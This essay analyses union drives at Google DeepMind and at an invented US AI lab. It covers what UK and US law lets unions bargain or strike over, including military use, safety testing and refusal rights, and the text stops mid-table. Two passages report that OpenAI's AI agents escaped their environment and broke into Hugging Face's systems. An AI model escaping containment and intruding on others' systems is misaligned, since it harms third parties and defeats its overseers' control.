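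On May 5 the CWU published a letter asking Google to recognize it and Unite as joint representatives. The employees wanted Google to stop the US and Israeli militaries from using its AI. They also made three more specific demands:

- Google should restore its promise on weapons and surveillance.
- An independent body should oversee ethics.
- Each employee should have the right to refuse to contribute to a project on moral grounds.

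Google replied that there had been "no vote to unionize," which was correct in the sense that DeepMind's staff as a whole had not voted.

On May 19 the company refused to recognize the union voluntarily but offered talks through Acas, a state-funded conciliation service. A spokesperson called this "a standard next step," according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026). The rules allow 20 working days for the talks, which the two sides can agree to extend.

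The talks did not produce an agreement. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, complained that management had left the talks to human resources staff, who treated them as "an administrative box-ticking exercise." Google DeepMind spokesman Tom Hewett said the company had acted in good faith and had listened to employees who opposed a union as well as those who wanted one. Both statements come from a WIRED report that Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026) summarizes.

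On November 12 the CWU and Unite applied to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), the public body that can require a British employer to recognize a union. Since a change in the law on April 6, 2026, they no longer have to show that most of the proposed bargaining unit is likely to support them. At least 10 percent of the unit must still be union members, according to *Lowering the bar*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman. A union now wins a ballot with a simple majority of votes cast, according to a government notice, *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026). Previously, it also needed the support of 40 percent of the whole unit.

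In a unit of 1,200 people, the unions would need 120 members to apply for recognition. If 601 people voted, 301 votes could win recognition for the whole unit, whereas the old rule would have required 480. Steinhorn reports that the organizers hope more than half the unit will vote. The unions could still win legally on a low turnout, but they would have a weak basis for demanding a say over Google's customers.

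The size of the unit is uncertain. The application covers roughly 1,000 staff in "product-focused roles," according to Bot Mutiny, while Steinhorn gives 1,200 for the London office, which may be a different group. If the unions and the company cannot agree on who belongs in the unit, the CAC decides. The same CWU branch and the Wikimedia Foundation could not agree on whether to include managers in the unit there, so the CAC scheduled a hearing for October 29 and expected to decide by November 20, according to Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026).

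A ballot at DeepMind is likely but not settled, and reports also differ on how close it is. On December 1, Steinhorn called the election "upcoming" and wrote that employees would vote "soon." In mid-November the organizers expected a ballot in the coming months, but it had no date and the CAC had not yet ruled on the application.

Another union, Prospect, is also recruiting at Google. On November 2 the company agreed to let Prospect meet staff in its UK offices, three days after unions gained a new legal right to enter workplaces. Employers that keep refusing access can be fined up to £500,000. Prospect wants a say over pay, flexible working and how Google introduces AI. It opposed the TUC's campaign against higher military spending, so it is unlikely to make the same demands as the DeepMind organizers.

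### Pay, hours and holidays

Winning the ballot would not oblige Google to discuss military contracts. Under Schedule A1 of the *Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992*, compulsory recognition covers only "negotiations relating to pay, hours and holidays," unless the two sides agree to add other matters. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind's management has made this point to employees, and management is essentially right about compulsory recognition.

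The courts have read "pay, hours and holidays" fairly broadly. In the Court of Appeal's *British Airline Pilots Association v Jet2.Com Ltd* (2017), an airline that had been forced to recognize a pilots' union refused to negotiate over most of the union's proposals for work schedules. The court held that a proposal only has to relate to pay, hours or holidays, and need not set a number of hours or give each pilot a contractual right. The airline therefore had to negotiate over a joint committee to monitor schedules, because schedules determine when pilots work. But the union conceded that a rest lounge for pilots on standby did not relate to hours, and the court warned that some proposals would be too remotely connected to pay, hours or holidays.

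A ban on military customers is much further from pay and hours than the lounge was. The right to refuse projects is slightly closer. The unions could propose that nobody lose salary or a bonus for refusing a project. Because that concerns pay, Google would have to negotiate over it but would not have to accept it. The court made this distinction in the pilots' case, when it said the airline had confused the subject of negotiations with their outcome.

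Google could voluntarily agree to much more, including an ethics body, notice of new military work or a full right of refusal. The minister who introduced the short list in Parliament called it "minimalist" and expected that both sides would find it restrictive and so be encouraged to negotiate a wider agreement. Google has so far shown no sign of wanting a wider agreement.

Even a signed promise might not be enforceable in court. British law presumes that an agreement between a union and an employer is not legally binding unless it is in writing and says it is binding. Some terms, however, become part of each employee's contract, and the employee can enforce them. In one case, British Airways had agreed to minimum numbers of cabin crew, but judges found the promise "binding only in honour," partly because a few employees could otherwise have grounded a flight. A right of refusal could be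 written into individual contracts fairly easily. A promise not to make weapons is more like the crew numbers, so the unions would need Google to state that it was binding.

### When British law protects a strike

A British union may strike over subjects that the employer has no duty to negotiate over. But the law protects the union from lawsuits only if it is acting in a trade dispute with the employer and follows the rules on ballots and notice. Since 1982, a trade dispute has had to relate "wholly or mainly" to matters listed in the law, which include terms of employment, physical working conditions and how work is allocated.

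The closest precedent is *British Broadcasting Corporation v Hearn* (1977). Union members at the BBC who opposed apartheid threatened to stop a satellite broadcast of the Cup Final, a soccer match, because viewers in South Africa could receive it. The Court of Appeal ruled that this was not a trade dispute. But Lord Denning said it might have become one if the union had asked for a contract clause excusing members from such broadcasts and the BBC had refused.

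Parliament later narrowed the definition, and judges began to look more closely at unions' motives. In a 1983 case about the telecommunications company Mercury, the Court of Appeal examined a union's documents and letters. It concluded that the union probably could not show that its dispute arose from fears about jobs rather than political objections to government policy, according to Brightmine's *Mercury Communications Ltd v (1) Scott-Garner (2) the Post Office Engineering Union* (1983).

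A later case helps employees who object to particular work. Teachers threatened industrial action after their headteacher told them to teach a violent pupil whom the school had expelled but was forced to take back. The Independent reported that in 2003 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, unanimously ruled that this was a trade dispute because it concerned what the teachers were obliged to do.

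The table applies these rules to the DeepMind demands.

| Demand | Must Google negotiate after compulsory recognition? | Would the law protect a strike over it? |
|---|---|---|
| End US and Israeli military use | No | Probably not, because the main issue is a customer |
| Restore the promise on weapons and surveillance | No | Probably not |
| Create an independent ethics body | Probably not | Doubtful, unless its main task is to decide what work employees must do |
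| Give employees a right of refusal | Only over related terms such as pay | Probably, if this is the main issue |

The last demand, for a right of refusal, offers the best basis for a lawful strike, but the unions' publicity could weaken their case. The CWU announced the campaign as an attempt to end military use of Google's AI. If it later called a strike over the right of refusal, Google could cite that announcement as evidence that the demand was a means of forcing it to drop its military contracts.

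### Research strikes

In May, DeepMind staff in several countries were considering "research strikes," in which they would stop work they expected to significantly improve core products such as the Gemini assistant, Computer Weekly reported. They would presumably keep doing other work, so a researcher might stop testing a new training method for Gemini but continue to fix bugs and review colleagues' code.

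A research strike would cause little immediate disruption, because users could still reach the existing model. It would put pressure on DeepMind by delaying the next model while competitors continued to improve theirs. DeepMind would also struggle to replace experienced researchers quickly. However, nobody can predict which experiments will lead to a significant improvement, so management might not notice a small strike, and the organizers could not easily check who was taking part.

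In Britain, a union can lawfully organize a partial refusal if it meets the same conditions as for a full strike. But the employer may refuse to accept partial work and withhold all pay. A London council did so in the 1980s, when an officer spent about five weeks doing everything except answering councillors' inquiries, and the Court of Appeal upheld the decision. DeepMind's American staff would take a greater risk than their London colleagues, because US law does not protect partial refusals.

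### A lifelong ban on criticism

Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer who had supported the union drive, resigned over the company's current military contracts, as Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. She was concerned that the contracts did not require enough human oversight of automated decisions to kill. She also made public a non-disparagement clause in DeepMind's employment contract that barred researchers from expressing negative opinions about the company for the rest of their lives.

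Liguori told Steinhorn that she had found no other frontier lab with such a restrictive clause. OpenAI had a comparable one until May 2024. That month it released former employees from most such agreements, after news reports that they could lose vested shares if they refused to sign. After Liguori's campaign, DeepMind began looking at changing its existing contracts. If it does, she will have won through publicity a change that the unions could not have forced Google to negotiate.

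British law already prevents such clauses from blocking protected whistleblowing, but an employee's opinion that a lawful contract is immoral may not qualify for that protection. The clause matters for safety as well as for the union because former employees are often best able to explain a secret project's risks to outsiders.

### Organizing at US labs

The DeepMind organizers hope that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic will copy their approach in Britain. In the United States, Steinhorn reports, interest in unions has grown at Meta, Google and Microsoft amid layoffs and increased monitoring of employees. Much of that interest concerns jobs, and members of the Alphabet Workers Union rallied in July for job protections.

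One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that AI workers in the United States seemed more worried about threats to humanity's survival than about military contracts, and that this could start a union movement of its own. The employee also thought that Anthropic's staff were unusually loyal to Amodei, but that some supported organizing, partly because they feared corporate governance changes that would concentrate power. These are one anonymous outsider's impressions, and Steinhorn is sympathetic to the union.

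*Pacing the Frontier* is better evidence that many employees share a concern about safety. But its signers worked for several companies, and a union election requires enough support at a single employer. Some signers may also have been managers whom US labor law excludes from such elections. Signing a union petition can also feel much riskier than signing a letter whose main demand is addressed to the government.

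## Drafting safety and military-use demands for a US AI lab

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* could ask for slower AI development in general terms, but a union at one of their employers would have to write demands specific enough for an arbitrator to apply. US law would determine which of those demands the union could strike over.

Suppose a union wins an election at Larkfield AI, an invented company in California. The union represents 1,000 researchers and engineers, but not team leads with real power over colleagues' pay or assignments. Larkfield sells access to a general-purpose AI model and already has a contract with the Pentagon. The union proposes eight clauses.

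| Clause | Draft text | Probable class |
|---|---|---|
| Safety testing | "Before each major release, at least 12 employees shall spend 30 working days on safety testing." | Mandatory for the staffing, permissive for the delay |
| Refusal | "The company shall not discipline an employee who declines, on moral grounds, work whose main purpose is military." | Mandatory |
| Outside reports | "The company shall not discipline an employee who in good faith reports a serious danger from a model to a public authority." | Mandatory |
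| Signatures | "An employee may remove her name from a safety report." | Mandatory |
| Incident review | "Three union and three company members shall review each serious incident within ten working days and may recommend changes." | Mandatory for dangers to employees, permissive for dangers to the public |
| Notice | "The company shall give 60 days' notice of new military work and bargain over its effects on employees." | Mandatory |
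| Severance | "If the company drops a commitment in Appendix A, an employee who resigns within 90 days shall receive six months' pay and the shares due to her within a year." | Probably mandatory, but open to challenge |
| Weapons ban | "The company shall not develop AI for weapons or sell AI to the customers in Appendix B." | Permissive for the first half, possibly illegal for the second |

These classes are predictions based on analogies with older cases about hospitals, newspapers and factories, because there is no known ruling on such clauses at an AI lab.

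Lawyers disagree even about the more common question of whether employers must bargain over replacing employees with AI. Some legal scholars regard such replacement as a new form of subcontracting, which would oblige the employer to bargain, as in *Fibreboard*. Others think the duty depends on whether the employer wants to cut labor costs or change its business. The researchers May and Paris found that AI's "ambiguous status as a subject of bargaining" holds unions back, according to Rutgers' *How Labor Movements May Help Rebalance Power in the Technology Sector*. Unions have already won safeguards including limits on surveillance and protections against job losses, the Economic Policy Institute reports. Those terms concern how employers use AI on their own staff, whereas Larkfield's union also wants a say in the AI the company sells.

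### Safety testing and incident review

The testing clause is modeled on nurses' staffing ratios. The union would argue that with too few testers, each one works longer hours under more pressure. This is a good argument for the required number of testers but a weaker one for the 30-day minimum testing period, because that would delay the release, which Larkfield would call a decision about its product.

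The union could reword the clause to say "No employee shall have to complete a safety evaluation with fewer than 11 colleagues or in fewer than 30 working days." This version is about the testers' workload, so the union could probably strike for it. But Larkfield could comply by releasing a model without a full evaluation, or by giving the testing to contractors or AI agents. To prevent Larkfield from reassigning the testing, the union would need another clause reserving it for union members, which the union could defend as protecting their existing work.

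A breach would be easy to prove, since testers can count colleagues and days, but choosing a remedy would be harder. The original clause requires 360 days of work (12 people for 30 days). If Larkfield assigned eight people for 20 days, it would fall 200 days short. An arbitrator who charged the company only for the missing work, as in the Mount Sinai cases, would award $300,000 at $1,500 a day. A lab that wanted to release a model before a competitor might gladly pay that. The contract could instead let an arbitrator hear the case within days and order the missing tests before release. However, letting an arbitrator hold back a product would make the clause look more like a permissive one.

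The incident committee resembles the airlines' review committees. Larkfield would have to bargain over a committee that examined dangers to its own staff, such as threats from an angry user, but it could probably refuse to discuss a joint review of damage a model did to a customer's computers. The union's best reply is that such a review affects discipline, because managers may blame the engineers involved. The union could propose that Larkfield not punish employees for honest mistakes they report to the committee.

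The committee should only make recommendations. If its members decided which models the company released, Larkfield could argue, as Yeshiva University did about its professors, that they had become managers. But a company can easily neglect an advisory body. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to an independent ethics board, which met in 2015 and never again (Lovely, *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, 2026). Because Larkfield's clause sets a ten-day deadline, an arbitrator could order the company to hold the meeting, and to supply the incident records if the contract required that, but not to follow the committee's advice.

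### Refusals, outside reports and signatures

The refusal clause concerns assignments and discipline, which an employer must normally bargain over. Larkfield could cite *Ampersand*, the Santa Barbara newspaper case, and argue that the clause is really an attempt to control its product. The clause is easier to defend if it lets the company give the refused work to someone else. Under such a clause, an employee could refuse at once, and if Larkfield punished her, an arbitrator could reverse the punishment and award lost pay.

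The definition of military work matters most. A definition based on "main purpose" might cover 40 people who adapt Larkfield's model for the Pentagon, but not the hundreds who train the general model that the Pentagon also uses. Steinhorn reports that the DeepMind organizers want a broader right to withdraw their work from technology that may enable governments to kill civilians indiscriminately or conduct surveillance. Almost any advanced model could fit that description, so an employee could refuse most of her job, and few companies would agree to that.

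A right of refusal can also amount to an illegal boycott agreement. The NLRB explains that a contract may let employees refuse to cross a picket line if the strike is lawful and is against the picketed employer. A clause covering every picket line is illegal because some picket lines support secondary boycotts. By analogy, a clause that let employees refuse all work for one named customer might be illegal, even though it only protects individuals. A safer clause would describe a type of work, leave the choice to each employee and let the company reassign the task.

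The clause on outside reports is probably a mandatory subject of bargaining because it limits employee discipline. Larkfield might invoke the "core purposes" exception from the Pottstown Mercury case, since a leak could help competitors copy its model. But that exception has rarely helped employers outside journalism, and this clause covers only reports to public authorities.

The clause would help employees like the Orchard Park nurses, whom section 7 did not protect when they called a hotline out of concern for their patients. A 2025 California law, SB 53, already protects some staff at frontier AI companies who report catastrophic risks. The contract would cover more employees and a wider range of dangers, and a dismissed employee could take her case to an arbitrator.

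The signature clause is modeled on newspaper byline clauses. It takes little control away from management, because Larkfield could still publish the report. It is also the easiest clause to enforce, because anyone can see whose names appear, and an arbitrator could order a corrected version. But readers would not know that anyone had objected. The union could add, "The report shall state how many contributors withheld their names." That would warn outsiders, but Larkfield would have a stronger case for refusing to bargain over it, because it would dictate part of a company publication.

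### Notice and severance

The closest precedent for the notice clause is the U.S. Supreme Court's *First National Maintenance Corp. v. NLRB*, in which the employer had to bargain only over the effects of what Justice Blackmun described as a decision to end a contract with a customer. Starting work for a new military customer is a similar decision. Its effects could include new assignments, background checks and job losses for workers who fail them. If Larkfield gave no notice, an arbitrator could order it to bargain, as in the Politico case, but the military work might already be under way by then.

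Larkfield would probably respond with a clause reserving decisions about technology to management. In Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails*, Adam Forman, a lawyer at Epstein Becker & Green, said that such language lets employers make the decisions about AI, but that they must still notify the union and discuss how the technology affects employees. It is less clear how much of its right to bargain a union gives up by accepting a vaguely worded clause, because the NLRB has switched between requiring a "clear and unmistakable" waiver and accepting more general wording. The union should therefore list its eight subjects as exceptions to any such clause.

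The severance clause adapts the French conscience clause to a company that pays its staff partly in shares. The shares usually vest, or become the employee's property, over several years, so someone who resigns early loses any that have not vested. Severance and shares are forms of pay, so Larkfield must bargain over them. It could object that the clause penalizes a change in company policy. Larkfield could rely on *Ampersand* less than a newspaper could, because that decision rested mainly on freedom of the press, but the court also said that the quality of any employer's product is management's business.

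This clause could cost Larkfield far more than a missed safety test. If 200 employees resigned, and each received $200,000 in severance and $500,000 in shares, the company would owe $140 million. An arbitrator would decide whether it owed the money by comparing its new policy with the commitments in Appendix A. She could apply a promise to test every model for its ability to help make biological weapons, but a promise to develop AI responsibly would be too vague to be of much use.

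### Turning a product demand into a working condition

A union can often recast a demand about a product by asking what the product requires employees to do, what happens to those who object and what they would lose by leaving. Suppose Larkfield's union wants the company to stop making software that selects targets for drones. The union probably could not strike directly for that demand, but it could propose three narrower terms.

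| Subject | Recast demand | What Larkfield could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Assignments | Nobody has to work on the targeting software | Give the work to willing employees |
| Discipline | Nobody faces punishment for warning managers that the software is unreliable | Ignore the warning |
| Pay | Anyone who resigns over the software receives severance | Pay the severance and keep selling |

All three terms protect employees who object, but none stops the drones from using the software. The terms could still discourage the project if enough skilled people refused to work on it or resigned. But Larkfield could buy its way out, and the people the drones endangered would have no rights under the contract.

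Recasting also fails if employees do not care about the working condition itself, as the *Ampersand* and Microsoft cases suggest. Before proposing a testing clause, for example, the union should ask testers about their hours and deadlines, and consider whether it would accept an offer that fixed those problems but let the company release the model on schedule. If it would refuse, its real aim is to delay the release, and a strike would be risky.

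### A ban on named customers

Suppose Appendix B lists the Pentagon and a private arms company. Section 8(e) of the NLRA bars an employer and a union from agreeing that the employer will "cease doing business with any other person." The arms company is clearly a person, because the definition in the NLRB's text of the Act includes corporations.

It is less clear whether the Pentagon counts as a "person" under the Act. The Act excludes the US government from its definition of "employer", but its definition of "person" does not mention governments. The union could argue that the Pentagon is not a "person", so a ban on selling to it falls outside section 8(e). In a 2019 patent case, the Supreme Court presumed that "person" in a federal statute excludes the federal government unless the context shows otherwise. But the Act only says what "person" "includes", so the list may not be complete, and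 the NLRB has treated local governments as persons in boycott cases.

Courts also look at a clause's purpose. The union would say it wants to spare its members from helping to make weapons. In *National Woodwork*, the Supreme Court upheld the carpenters' refusal to hang factory-cut doors because it preserved their work. But the appeals court had read the same clause as an illegal product boycott, according to Justia, so judges can disagree about a union's purpose. A customer ban is harder to defend because it preserves no work and might eliminate some.

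A better argument for the union is that Larkfield is not a neutral employer, because the union objects to what Larkfield itself does. The NLRB's *Secondary boycotts (Section 8(b)(4))* page explains that the law on secondary boycotts protects neutral employers from disputes that are not their own. Larkfield could answer with the case of the dockworkers who boycotted Soviet cargo, in which the Supreme Court made no exception for political aims. But unlike Larkfield's union, which wants Larkfield to change its own conduct, those dockworkers wanted nothing from the companies they harmed. It is unclear which argument would win.

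A union may not strike to get an agreement that section 8(e) forbids, and businesses harmed by the strike can sue for damages. Enforcing such an agreement could also be illegal. A federal appeals court has ruled that a union's demand for arbitration was itself an unlawful attempt to make one business stop dealing with another.

The safer course is to delete Appendix B and ban a type of product, for example, "The company shall not train models to select human targets." This clause limits what Larkfield makes without naming anyone it must avoid. The clause is probably a lawful permissive term, though Larkfield could still sell its general model to the Pentagon for other purposes.

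### Security clearances and existing contracts

Classified work would make several clauses harder to use. The government decides who receives a security clearance, and the Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that outside reviewers generally may not review the merits of that decision. If an engineer lost her clearance, an arbitrator could not restore it. The arbitrator could order Larkfield to find her other work only if the contract required it, so reassignment is a useful subject for effects bargaining.

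Union negotiators without clearances could not read a classified contract, so the notice clause should require at least an unclassified summary of the new duties. The incident committee would need union members with clearances, so the government would have some control over who could serve. The clause on outside reports could not protect someone who gave classified information to an unauthorized person, but federal law protects many employees of defense contractors who report certain dangers or violations to Congress or an inspector general.

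An existing Pentagon contract limits what the union can win immediately. If Larkfield had already accepted the Pentagon's "any lawful purpose" term, as Google and OpenAI did, a later promise to its union would not bind the Pentagon. Larkfield would have to honor the term or risk paying for a breach, so the union could realistically restrict only renewals and new contracts. Even those restrictions could not override the Defense Production Act, which lets the president require companies to accept and prioritize some defense orders.

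Small differences in wording matter here too. According to an internal memo by Dario Amodei that Lovely quotes, the Pentagon offered late in the talks to accept Anthropic's terms if Anthropic deleted one phrase about "analysis of bulk acquired data." Amodei thought this phrase exactly matched the kind of surveillance Anthropic feared most. Larkfield's union would need to know which uses the Pentagon actually wanted before it could write a meaningful limit.

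### When the lab refuses to discuss weapons

Larkfield agrees to discuss most of the clauses but refuses to discuss the weapons ban. This refusal is lawful because the ban is at most a permissive subject of bargaining. The union has already deleted the list of customers and now has three choices.

The union could drop its demand for a ban on military use. That would keep its other demands legally sound, but the union might lose members who joined mainly to stop weapons work.

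The union could offer to accept a raise one percentage point smaller in return for a three-year ban on weapons work. Larkfield's 1,000 employees earn an average of $400,000, so this would save the company $4 million a year. Each member would give up about $4,000 a year, including those who don't object to weapons work. Larkfield might accept if it had no plans to make weapons software, but not if it expected to earn $50 million from it. When the contract expired, the company could drop the ban and refuse to discuss it again.

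The union's last option is to refuse to sign any contract without the ban, which would repeat Borg-Warner's mistake. In the opinion reprinted by Open Casebook, the company broke the law by continuing to insist on a ballot clause after the union's negotiators said they would not accept it "under any conditions." If Larkfield's union insisted on the ban in the same way, the NLRB could order it to stop, and employees who struck for the ban could lose their jobs.

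Larkfield might hesitate to fire them. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind's managers worry about losing researchers because they are hard to replace, and that the lab has had no layoffs in years. But Larkfield could dismiss a few organizers and keep everyone else.

The union's best course is to offer the trade once and, if Larkfield declines, to state in writing before any strike vote that it will sign a contract without the ban. It could then strike over the refusal and severance clauses, as long as it really would settle for them. Members could still campaign for the ban through petitions and lobbying, but they should keep that separate from the strike.

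Larkfield might also offer a staff safety panel appointed by management in place of the joint incident committee. This could be illegal because the NLRA forbids employers to dominate or support a "labor organization", a term that includes employee committees that deal with the employer over working conditions. A panel that negotiated over testers' workloads would probably count as a labor organization, but one that gave only technical advice might not.

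If Larkfield also refused to discuss the testing clause, the union could file a charge and ask the NLRB to rule that safety testing is a working condition. The ruling would help or hurt employees at every US lab, and the board's Republican majority makes a defeat more likely. Student workers at Stanford recently withdrew a union petition because it might have given the board a chance to overturn a 2016 decision letting student workers at private universities bargain, according to OnLabor's *Stanford RAs Withdraw Their Union Petition Amid Threat to Columbia* (2026). Larkfield's union would do better to limit the clause to testers' workloads and win it in negotiations.

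## Whether AI-lab unions should make these demands

The law determines which clauses Larkfield's union may strike over, but not whether the union should want them. Employees could be wrong about a danger, or they could be right and still achieve nothing because a competitor takes over the work.

### The case for the demands

The main practical argument is that AI companies cannot easily replace their researchers. Lovely, a journalist who has written a book about the industry, calls them an irreplaceable part of training more capable models. The blogger Scott Alexander argued in November 2026 that researchers have leverage because they are scarce. Companies compete intensely for them. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) describes how Thinking Machines Lab lost a series of employees within a week, several of whom returned to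 OpenAI.

Because AI researchers are scarce, they can also easily leave instead of organizing. A researcher who dislikes her lab's policy can take a job at a more careful one. A commenter on the online forum post *Unions for AI safety?* pointed out that the labs she avoids then have fewer employees who share her concerns.

Another argument is that employees see dangers before outsiders do. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped their intended environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The people who run such agents may notice warning signs long before a regulator does. Sofia Liguori, the engineer who resigned from DeepMind over its military contracts, told Steinhorn that AI regulation cannot succeed unless workers have the power to speak.

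But people who see a danger first can still misjudge it. Airline pilots knew their cockpits better than anyone, and their union was still wrong about needing a third crew member. Early knowledge is a good reason to let employees report dangers and have someone check their evidence, but a weaker reason to let them decide what the company does.

A contract is also harder to abandon than a promise. Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance in 2025. Anthropic has removed a pledge to halt development of its models if it could not control their risks, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). Both companies could do this without their employees' consent, which a union contract would have required.

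Even a contract needs someone willing to enforce it. Lovely reports that when Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to clauses barring military use of the lab's technology. In 2017 DeepMind's founders tried to break away. Google raised the pay and share awards of the founders and their staff, and they stayed. The military clauses did not last. A union would have its own officers and an arbitrator to enforce its contract, but Google could make its members a similar offer.

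### Objections to safety demands

Some critics, including a commenter on the forum post *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?*, doubt that employees care as much about safety as managers do. Several senior managers are worried. Fortune (2026) reported that the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In September, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved "alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Alignment means making AI systems reliably do what people intend. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's managers paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, although no union contract required it.

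The best-known use of employee power at an AI lab also had little to do with safety. On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board controlled a nonprofit whose mission was to make AI benefit humanity, so it did not have to put investors first. Victor and Efrati reported in *Three Senior OpenAI Researchers Resign as Crisis Deepens* that Pachocki and two other senior researchers resigned that Friday night. Efrati reported in *Dozens of Staffers Quit OpenAI After Sutskever Says Altman Won’t Return* that dozens more employees said on Sunday they were quitting, after hearing that Altman would not return.

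Almost all of OpenAI's staff eventually signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, a board member who had supported Altman's dismissal. Within two days of the letter, the company agreed to Altman's return, and most of the board left.

Many of the signers also had money at stake. OpenAI was planning a sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the company's collapse would have ended the sale. Critics can reasonably conclude that employees used their leverage to defeat the one body that could have put caution ahead of growth.

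However, the letter does not show that the signers were indifferent to safety. The board had explained very little, and the signers argued that it had endangered the company's mission. The first three researchers to resign included Aleksander Madry, who led a team that evaluated AI's risks, and Pachocki, who now warns against scaling too fast. Threatening to quit was also much less risky than usual, because Microsoft had offered everyone a job. Employees who struck for more safety testing would probably have no such offer.

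Employees who own shares can lose money by delaying a product for safety, even if they worry about its risks. Suppose a Larkfield engineer is due to receive shares worth $500,000, and two extra months of testing would let a competitor take enough customers to cut her shares' value by a tenth, or $50,000. Executives usually hold far more shares, so this conflict of interest is not a reason to trust them instead. Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies warned in 2024 that the companies had "strong financial incentives" to limit oversight, The Spokesman-Review reported.

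Concern about safety also appears to extend beyond executives. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,300 employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier* by September. It also cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher saw a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. But signing or answering a survey requires much less sacrifice than striking, so nobody knows how many would give up pay or shares.

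A union can reduce this risk by asking only for minimums. Larkfield's contract could require at least 30 days of testing and leave managers free to take longer or stop a project. This would guard against careless managers without giving the union power to rush a project.

### An objection to military-use demands

The main objection to military-use demands is that elected governments should decide military policy. Officials answer to voters and see secret intelligence about threats, while labs hire engineers for their technical skills. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind made a related argument for dropping Google's weapons promise. In an interview that Lovely quotes, he said nobody could take for granted that democratic values would win.

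As with the dockworkers, the best reply is that workers who refuse a job do not forbid others from doing it. This supports an individual right to refuse work better than it supports a ban on military sales, which would also bind colleagues who want to do the work.

The objection is weaker for domestic surveillance. Amodei told Anthropic's staff in a memo, which Lovely also quotes, that the military can legally buy private data about Americans and use AI to build profiles of their loyalties and movements. Voters cannot easily control a government that watches them in secret, so employees have a stronger democratic case for refusing to build surveillance tools than for refusing to work on weapons against a foreign army.

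This objection hardly applies to safety testing, since no elected government has told Larkfield to test its models less. It would apply to a strike meant to stop AI development nationwide, because Congress could have ordered a pause and has not.

### Objections to both kinds of demand

The most common objection is that a rival will do whatever one lab refuses to do. Lovely writes that Palantir took over Project Maven after Google gave it up. He replies that employees at rival companies have leverage too, and that one successful refusal sets an example for others.

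The chance that a refusal stops a project is roughly the chance that the employer yields multiplied by the chance that no rival takes over the work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Larkfield's engineers refuse to build targeting software and there is a 30 percent chance that the company gives up the contract. Three rivals could do the work, and each has a 60 percent chance of declining it. If they decide independently, the chance that all three decline is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 percent.

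| Case | Employer yields | No rival replaces the work | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only Larkfield's engineers organize | 30% | 22% | 6.5% |
| Larkfield's union doubles its chance of winning | 60% | 22% | 13% |
| Organizers at the rivals raise each one's chance of declining to 80% | 30% | 51% | 15% |

In this example, organizing at the other labs helps slightly more than doubling the union's strength at Larkfield would. Even a 6.5 percent chance may justify a right of refusal that requires little sacrifice from members, but it is a poor reason for them to risk their jobs in a strike.

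Safety testing does better in this calculation because a rival cannot cause an accident with Larkfield's model. A testing demand with the same 30 percent chance of success would have a 27 percent chance of producing the benefit if there were a 90 percent chance that rivals' conduct would not cancel it. The figure would be lower if the delay sent customers to a less careful lab or if the clause covered only one model. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August, it moved computing power to other models, which offset about 85 percent of the drop, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

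This problem applies fully to a general slowdown. *Pacing the Frontier* said that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" and therefore asked the government to help, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Foreign competition leaves some room for a short delay. A commenter on *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker, 2026) noted that a leading Chinese model released in October scored about as well on one index as an American model had in April. By that measure, American labs would keep their lead if they spent a few weeks on testing, but could lose it if they delayed for a year.

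A union might also trade safety for pay. A commenter on *Unions for AI safety?* noted that workers often act to protect themselves but seldom act over harms to others, such as pollution. Many American unions see reasons to back the AI industry despite predictions of widespread job losses, according to Mills Rodrigo's *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (2026). British unions with members in weapons plants have likewise campaigned for military spending. At Larkfield, managers could offer a larger raise if the union dropped its testing clause, and a majority of members might accept.

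Unions do not always make that choice. Chicago's teachers held out in 2019 for more nurses and social workers as well as a raise. But those staff made teachers' own jobs easier, and a ban on military sales would not make a Larkfield engineer's job easier. Members who care most about such terms could ask the union to hold a separate vote before dropping any of them, which would at least make the trade visible.

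Some economists object to unions in general because, like cartels, they raise prices. US antitrust law usually forbids companies to agree on prices but largely exempts employees who jointly demand higher wages. At Larkfield, the effect on prices would probably be modest. A 10 percent raise for 1,000 people who earn an average of $400,000 would cost $40 million a year. If the company had $2 billion in annual sales and passed on the whole cost, its prices would rise by 2 percent.

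A union that delays a model or blocks a sale restricts supply, as a cartel does to raise prices. This is harmful if the product is safe and useful. But if the product endangers people who neither make nor buy it, the market may supply too much of it, and a limit can leave society better off. A union has no special ability to set that limit correctly, however. It can also lose its exemption from antitrust law by helping employers restrict competition among themselves, so it would need legal advice before asking several labs to agree on a slower pace.

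### How long the leverage could last

All these arguments assume that labs need their researchers, and AI already does a growing share of the research. By mid-August, AI agents in OpenAI's research organization did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. Before June, the agents had worked fewer total hours than the humans. An hour of agent time is not necessarily worth an hour of a researcher's time, but the agents are improving.

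| Tasks given to OpenAI's agents | Completed without human help, March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
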